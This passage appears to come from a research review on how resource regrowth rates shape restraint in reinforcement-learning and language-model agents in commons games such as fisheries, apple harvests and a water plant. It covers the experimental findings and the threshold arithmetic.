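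Long runs with language models are expensive. Piatti and colleagues estimated that a twelve-month simulation cost about 5 dollars with GPT-4o and 20 with Claude-3 Opus. At the same cost per month, a 150-month run would have cost about 60 and 250 dollars. Reporting the stock in every round costs much less and can reveal the decline early. When a group takes 60 per cent of the fish in GovSim's lake each month, the stock takes 15 months to collapse, but it has already fallen by more than a third by the start of month three.

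## When agents learn inside the environment, can the two be separated?

A language model's weights stay fixed during a run, so a designer can put the same model in two different environments. A reinforcement-learning agent learns its behavior from the resource it trains on, so if the designer changes the regrowth rate and retrains the agent, both the resource and the agent's behavior change.

### How the resource shapes a policy

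A policy is a rule that links what an agent observes to what it does. During training, the learning algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected and less likely if it led to less. After hundreds or thousands of episodes, the agent has a settled way of behaving, although nobody told it how the resource regrows.

Regrowth affects learning through the rewards. When a resource refills at once, an agent that skips a harvest loses that reward, so training removes the habit. When a resource refills slowly, skipping a harvest can increase the agent's later rewards. But the agent can only learn this if the others leave something to regrow and the episode lasts long enough for it to see the benefit.

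The main experiments on this question date from 2017 to 2021 and used the small networks and learning algorithms of the time. They are useful for seeing how a resource shapes a policy, but the failures of those agents are not evidence of limits on learning agents today.

### A group that learns too well

Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone on a small map of apples. It learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible route. A lone agent has good reason to harvest sustainably, because no other agent can take the apples it leaves to regrow.

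Groups on a larger map went through three phases. Until about episode 900, the agents mostly wandered and picked the apples they came across. The apples stayed plentiful, and the groups collected nearly as many as they ever would. After that, the agents became so good at finding apples that they stripped the map. At the worst point, they ate every apple by about halfway through an episode and collected less than half as many as when they acted at random. From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered.

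The apples regrew by the same rule throughout training, so the regrowth rate alone can't explain why the group succeeded, failed and succeeded again. The result depended on how long the agents had been training.

Neither of the good phases involved much restraint. In the first, the agents were bad at harvesting. In the last, they had learned to knock rivals temporarily out of play, which left fewer agents to eat the apples. If each of twelve agents spends half its time out of play, only six are harvesting on average. When the researchers disabled this action, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. In another test, only one of twelve agents could knock others out, and it took over a territory and collected more apples than the rest.

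*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) likewise attributes sustainability in this game to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint. The paper adds a reputation system in which agents judge the behaviour they see, share their opinions with nearby agents and receive rewards that depend partly on their own reputation. It reports that spreading reputations led to larger harvests and more peaceful, sustainable behaviour. Reputation does not make apples grow faster, so this improvement came from what the agents learned.

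Whether untrained agents look sustainable depends on the resource, because agents acting at random can also exhaust it. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) put four random agents on a map with three apple trees and removed some of the apples at step 300. The agents ate the last apple in all 50 runs, after 760 steps on average.

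### How much restraint the water plant requires

The water plant of Pretorius and colleagues makes it possible to calculate how much restraint a resource requires. The plant starts with 0.5 units of water and gains a constant inflow c. With all four valves open, the controllers draw 0.1 units per step. The researchers trained agents at seven inflow rates from 0.1 down to 0.03 and measured restraint as the percentage of time a valve stayed closed.

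If the valves are closed for an average share q of the time, the controllers draw 0.1·(1 − q) per step. The water lasts indefinitely if this is no more than c, which gives

q ≥ 1 − c/0.1

The starting stock makes little difference. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, it lowers the required restraint by only half a percentage point.

The table also shows how long the water would last under two policies without learning. In the first, all four valves stay open. In the second, each controller opens its valve at random half the time, roughly as an untrained agent might.

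| Inflow c | Restraint needed | Steps until empty, valves always open | Steps until empty, valves open at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0% | never | never |
| 0.088 | 12% | 42 | never |
| 0.077 | 23% | 22 | never |
| 0.065 | 35% | 15 | never |
| 0.053 | 47% | 11 | almost never |
| 0.042 | 58% | 9 | about 63 |
| 0.030 | 70% | 8 | about 25 |

The researchers compared seven learning algorithms. In IA2C, the controllers learned independently. In NA2C, FPrint and ConseNet, they shared information with their neighbours, and in DIAL, CommNet and NeurComm, they also learned to send messages. In the main experiment, each controller received its own reward plus a tenth of each neighbour's.

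Agents generally learned more restraint as the inflow fell, as the formula requires. But when the inflow fell from 0.042 to 0.03, restraint dropped markedly under IA2C, NA2C and FPrint, although the restraint needed rose from 58 per cent to its highest level, 70 per cent.

Selfishness explains part of this. Suppose three controllers never close their valves and together draw 0.075 per step. An inflow of 0.088 then leaves 0.013 per step for the fourth. If it takes only that, it gets about 13 units over an episode, compared with about 1 unit if it keeps its valve open and the plant runs dry. Restraint therefore benefits even an agent that acts alone and cares only about itself, if it gives enough weight to later rewards. Below an inflow of 0.075, one agent can't save the plant, so it does best to take water while there is some. When rewards were entirely individual, most of the algorithms without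 messages did learn very little restraint.

But the incentives change at 0.075, well above the rate at which restraint dropped in the main experiment. Even when connected agents valued each other's rewards as much as their own, all seven algorithms still showed lower restraint at low inflow.

The last column of the table suggests another cause. At an inflow of 0.053 or more, agents that open their valves at random almost always keep the plant running for the whole episode, so they can experience what happens to water they leave behind. At 0.03, the plant is empty after about 25 steps, which gives agents little chance to discover that closing a valve brings more reward later. Scarcity can therefore prevent agents from learning the restraint they need.

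At low inflow, the algorithms with messages showed less restraint than those without. Pretorius and colleagues suggest that messages may have allowed more sophisticated cooperation. That is possible only if the agents without messages were closing their valves more than necessary, because coordination can't make the water flow in faster. Any group that shows less restraint than the inflow requires will drain the plant, however well its members communicate.

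### Turning inflow rates into cooperators and defectors

Pretorius and colleagues also varied the inflow rate during training to produce agents with different habits. Agents trained with plenty of water rarely closed a valve, while those trained with less showed more restraint. They labelled policies with less than 25 per cent restraint "defecting" and those with more than 35 per cent "cooperating", then mixed the two types in groups of four for 100 steps at an inflow of 0.055.

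In these experiments, an agent's "character" came partly from the resource. A controller that never closes its valve at an inflow of 0.1 takes only what the plant can replace. It becomes a defector only when the researchers move it to a plant with less water.

The label "cooperating" is also generous, because a group made up entirely of "cooperators" could still drain the plant. Four controllers at 35 per cent restraint draw 0.065 units per step from a plant that gains 0.055. The stock of 0.5 therefore shrinks by 0.01 per step and runs out after 50 steps, halfway through the test. The water would last the full 100 steps at 40 per cent restraint and indefinitely at 45 per cent.

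Many of the cooperating policies may have been well above the cut-off, and the controllers could see the water level, so some may have closed their valves more often as it fell. But too much restraint also reduces the supply in such a short test. Four controllers at 70 per cent restraint supply only 3 units of water in 100 steps and leave the rest in the plant. Two at 70 per cent and two at 10 per cent average 40 per cent, use up all the water just as the test ends and supply 6 units. This may be why, when connected agents fully shared their rewards, groups trained with IA2C, NA2C and FPrint earned most when they contained both types.

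In the main experiment, NeurComm was the only algorithm under which no agent could gain by switching from cooperating to defecting. Pretorius and colleagues take this as evidence that the design of a communication system affects cooperation, but some payoff estimates rested on very few distinct samples. The result may also depend on how restrained each algorithm's cooperators and defectors were, which the labels don't show.

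### What agents learned in the fishery

Danassis and colleagues trained groups of 2 to 64 agents in fisheries with different levels of scarcity. They scaled the fish stock with the number of agents and expressed it as a multiple of the limit above which even maximum effort can't destroy the fishery. At a multiple of 0.4, agents that fish at a constant rate have to fish at less than 40 per cent of their maximum effort, whatever the group size. Each agent saw only its own previous effort and catch, not the stock, the other agents or how many there were.

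The table shows the lowest multiple at which each group kept the fishery going for at least 475 of the 500 steps, averaged over eight training runs. In the last column, agents also saw a signal unrelated to fish.

| Agents | Lowest multiple sustained, no signal | Lowest multiple sustained, with signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
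| 64 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Without the signal, groups of 32 and 64 succeeded only where they no longer needed restraint. In the group of 32, every agent was fishing at no less than two thirds of maximum effort. The larger groups had as many fish per agent as the smaller ones, so scarcity doesn't explain their failure.

The likely reason is that agents in large groups can't see the effect of their own restraint. If all agents fish equally hard and one halves its effort, total effort falls by a quarter in a group of two but by less than 1 per cent in a group of 64. In the larger group, the other 63 agents are also changing their behaviour at the same time. The agent that holds back catches less but can hardly detect any benefit to the stock.

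The signal was a repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers, like the days of the week, with as many values as there were agents. The agents could use it to coordinate, though it added no fish and carried no information about the stock. In one group of four, two agents learned to fish on the first and third values and the other two on the second and fourth. In a group of two with three signal values instead of two, the agents took turns fishing on two of the values and mostly did not fish on the third.

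Danassis and colleagues report that the signal widened the range of sustainable fisheries by 46 per cent on average, with increases of 17 to 300 per cent. Counting successes by the 475-step standard also gives 46 per cent, as the number of sustained settings up to a multiple of 1 rises from 13 to 19 out of 36 for groups of 8 to 64. The 300 per cent increase comes from the group of 32, which went from one sustained setting to four.

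Some individual results changed much more. At a multiple of 0.4, eight agents lasted 11 steps without the signal and 491 with it. At a multiple of 1.0, groups of 64 lasted all 500 steps with or without the signal, but they caught about 18 times as much with it.

At multiples of 0.2 and 0.3, no group lasted more than about five steps on average, with or without the signal. Either fishery could have sustained four or forty agents indefinitely if they had always fished at 10 per cent of maximum effort. The agents did not find this policy. Scarcity made it hard to discover, because a few steps of heavy fishing ended the episode.

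The learning algorithm also mattered. The successful agents used PPO, which limits how much a policy can change in one update. With another algorithm, DDPG, the researchers found no sustainable policies at any setting, with or without the signal. This presumably applies only to fisheries that maximum effort would destroy, since no policy can empty the others. The result therefore depends on at least the resource, the algorithm and what the agents can observe.

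### Do policies carry over to another resource?

One way to separate a learned policy from its resource is to train agents on one resource, stop the learning and test them on another. A simple version of the water plant shows what to expect. Suppose controllers learn to draw exactly the inflow they trained with and then keep doing so in a different plant:

| Trained at inflow | Tested at 0.100 | Tested at 0.077 | Tested at 0.053 | Tested at 0.030 |
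|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | uses all inflow | empty in 22 steps | empty in 11 steps | empty in 8 steps |
| 0.077 | uses 77% | uses all inflow | empty in 21 steps | empty in 11 steps |
| 0.053 | uses 53% | uses 69% | uses all inflow | empty in 22 steps |
| 0.030 | uses 30% | uses 39% | uses 57% | uses all inflow |

Agents that learned their habits in a rich plant destroy a poor one, and those trained in a poor plant waste water when moved to a rich one. On a survival score, the agents trained under the greatest scarcity would look best in every plant.

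Agents can avoid both problems if they respond to the stock. Four controllers that open their valves only when the plant holds more than 0.25 units would survive at every inflow in the table, and would use nearly all the water once they had drawn down the initial stock. The controllers in the experiment could see the water level, so they could have learned such a rule. The fishery agents couldn't see the stock, but they could have estimated it from their catch, because the catch for a given effort rises and falls with the number of fish.

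Agents that train on only one resource have less incentive to learn a general rule. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2022, first released in 2021), McKee, Leibo and colleagues tested whether variety in training helps. In one of the study's four games, six agents harvested patches of apples. The researchers trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 maps, with ten training runs for each number of maps, and tested them on 100 new maps.

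The difference between the agents' results on familiar and new maps shrank as they trained on more maps, and was close to zero at about 1,000. This shows that policies can carry over to new layouts, but the maps differed only in the number, size and density of the patches. On every map, an apple regrew with a probability of 0.025 per step if at least three others remained in its patch, 0.005 if two remained and 0.001 if one did. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when the regrowth rate changes.

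It does show that a policy's results depend on how the other agents were trained. Agents trained on a single map earned most when they played with five agents trained on 10,000 maps. Agents trained on 10,000 maps earned least when the other five had trained on a single map. Varied training may have made agents more restrained, and those trained on one map may have taken advantage of this, but rewards alone can't confirm it.

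Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues came closer to testing a change in regrowth. They trained two agents to harvest 16 apples and rewarded them both for eating and for keeping the group able to withstand disruption. In the final test, which lasted up to 5,000 steps, they removed apples at step 1,250, temporarily slowed regrowth from step 2,500 and made one agent move at random from step 3,750 to 3,900. The agents ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of 500 episodes, less often than agents trained with ordinary rewards.

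This suggests that the choice of reward can make agents' policies more robust. But the test combined three disruptions, so the result doesn't show how well the agents coped with slower regrowth alone.

The mixed groups of Pretorius and colleagues are also a kind of transfer test, since they combined policies trained at different inflow rates. But the researchers sorted the policies by restraint and didn't report results by training rate. A full test would train agents at each of the seven inflow rates and then run every set of policies at all seven. If results depended mostly on the rate used in the test, the resource would be the main influence. Any differences between agents trained at different rates but tested in the same plant would come from what they had learned.

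Even this test can separate the agent from the environment only after training has ended. A policy that protects the water at every inflow may have learned to do so because of the plant in which it was trained.

### Habits formed before the first harvest

Language-model agents also learn their behavior in training, but usually not on the benchmark's lake. Their weights stay fixed during a run, and they adapt only to what they read and remember. A researcher can therefore change the regrowth rate without changing the model, just as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed the energy reserve. The same comparison with reinforcement learners requires frozen policies, because retraining at each rate would produce new agents.

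The first harvest also means something different for reinforcement learners and language models. An untrained reinforcement learner acts more or less at random, so its first harvest reveals almost nothing about the policy it will learn. A language model's first harvest shows how it responds to the prompt before it has any experience of the resource. Seven of the models tested in 2024 took everything in the first month of every run, before they could learn anything from the lake. In contrast, a water controller that never closes its valve after training at an inflow of 0.1 has learned that policy from its plant, and the policy is correct for that plant.
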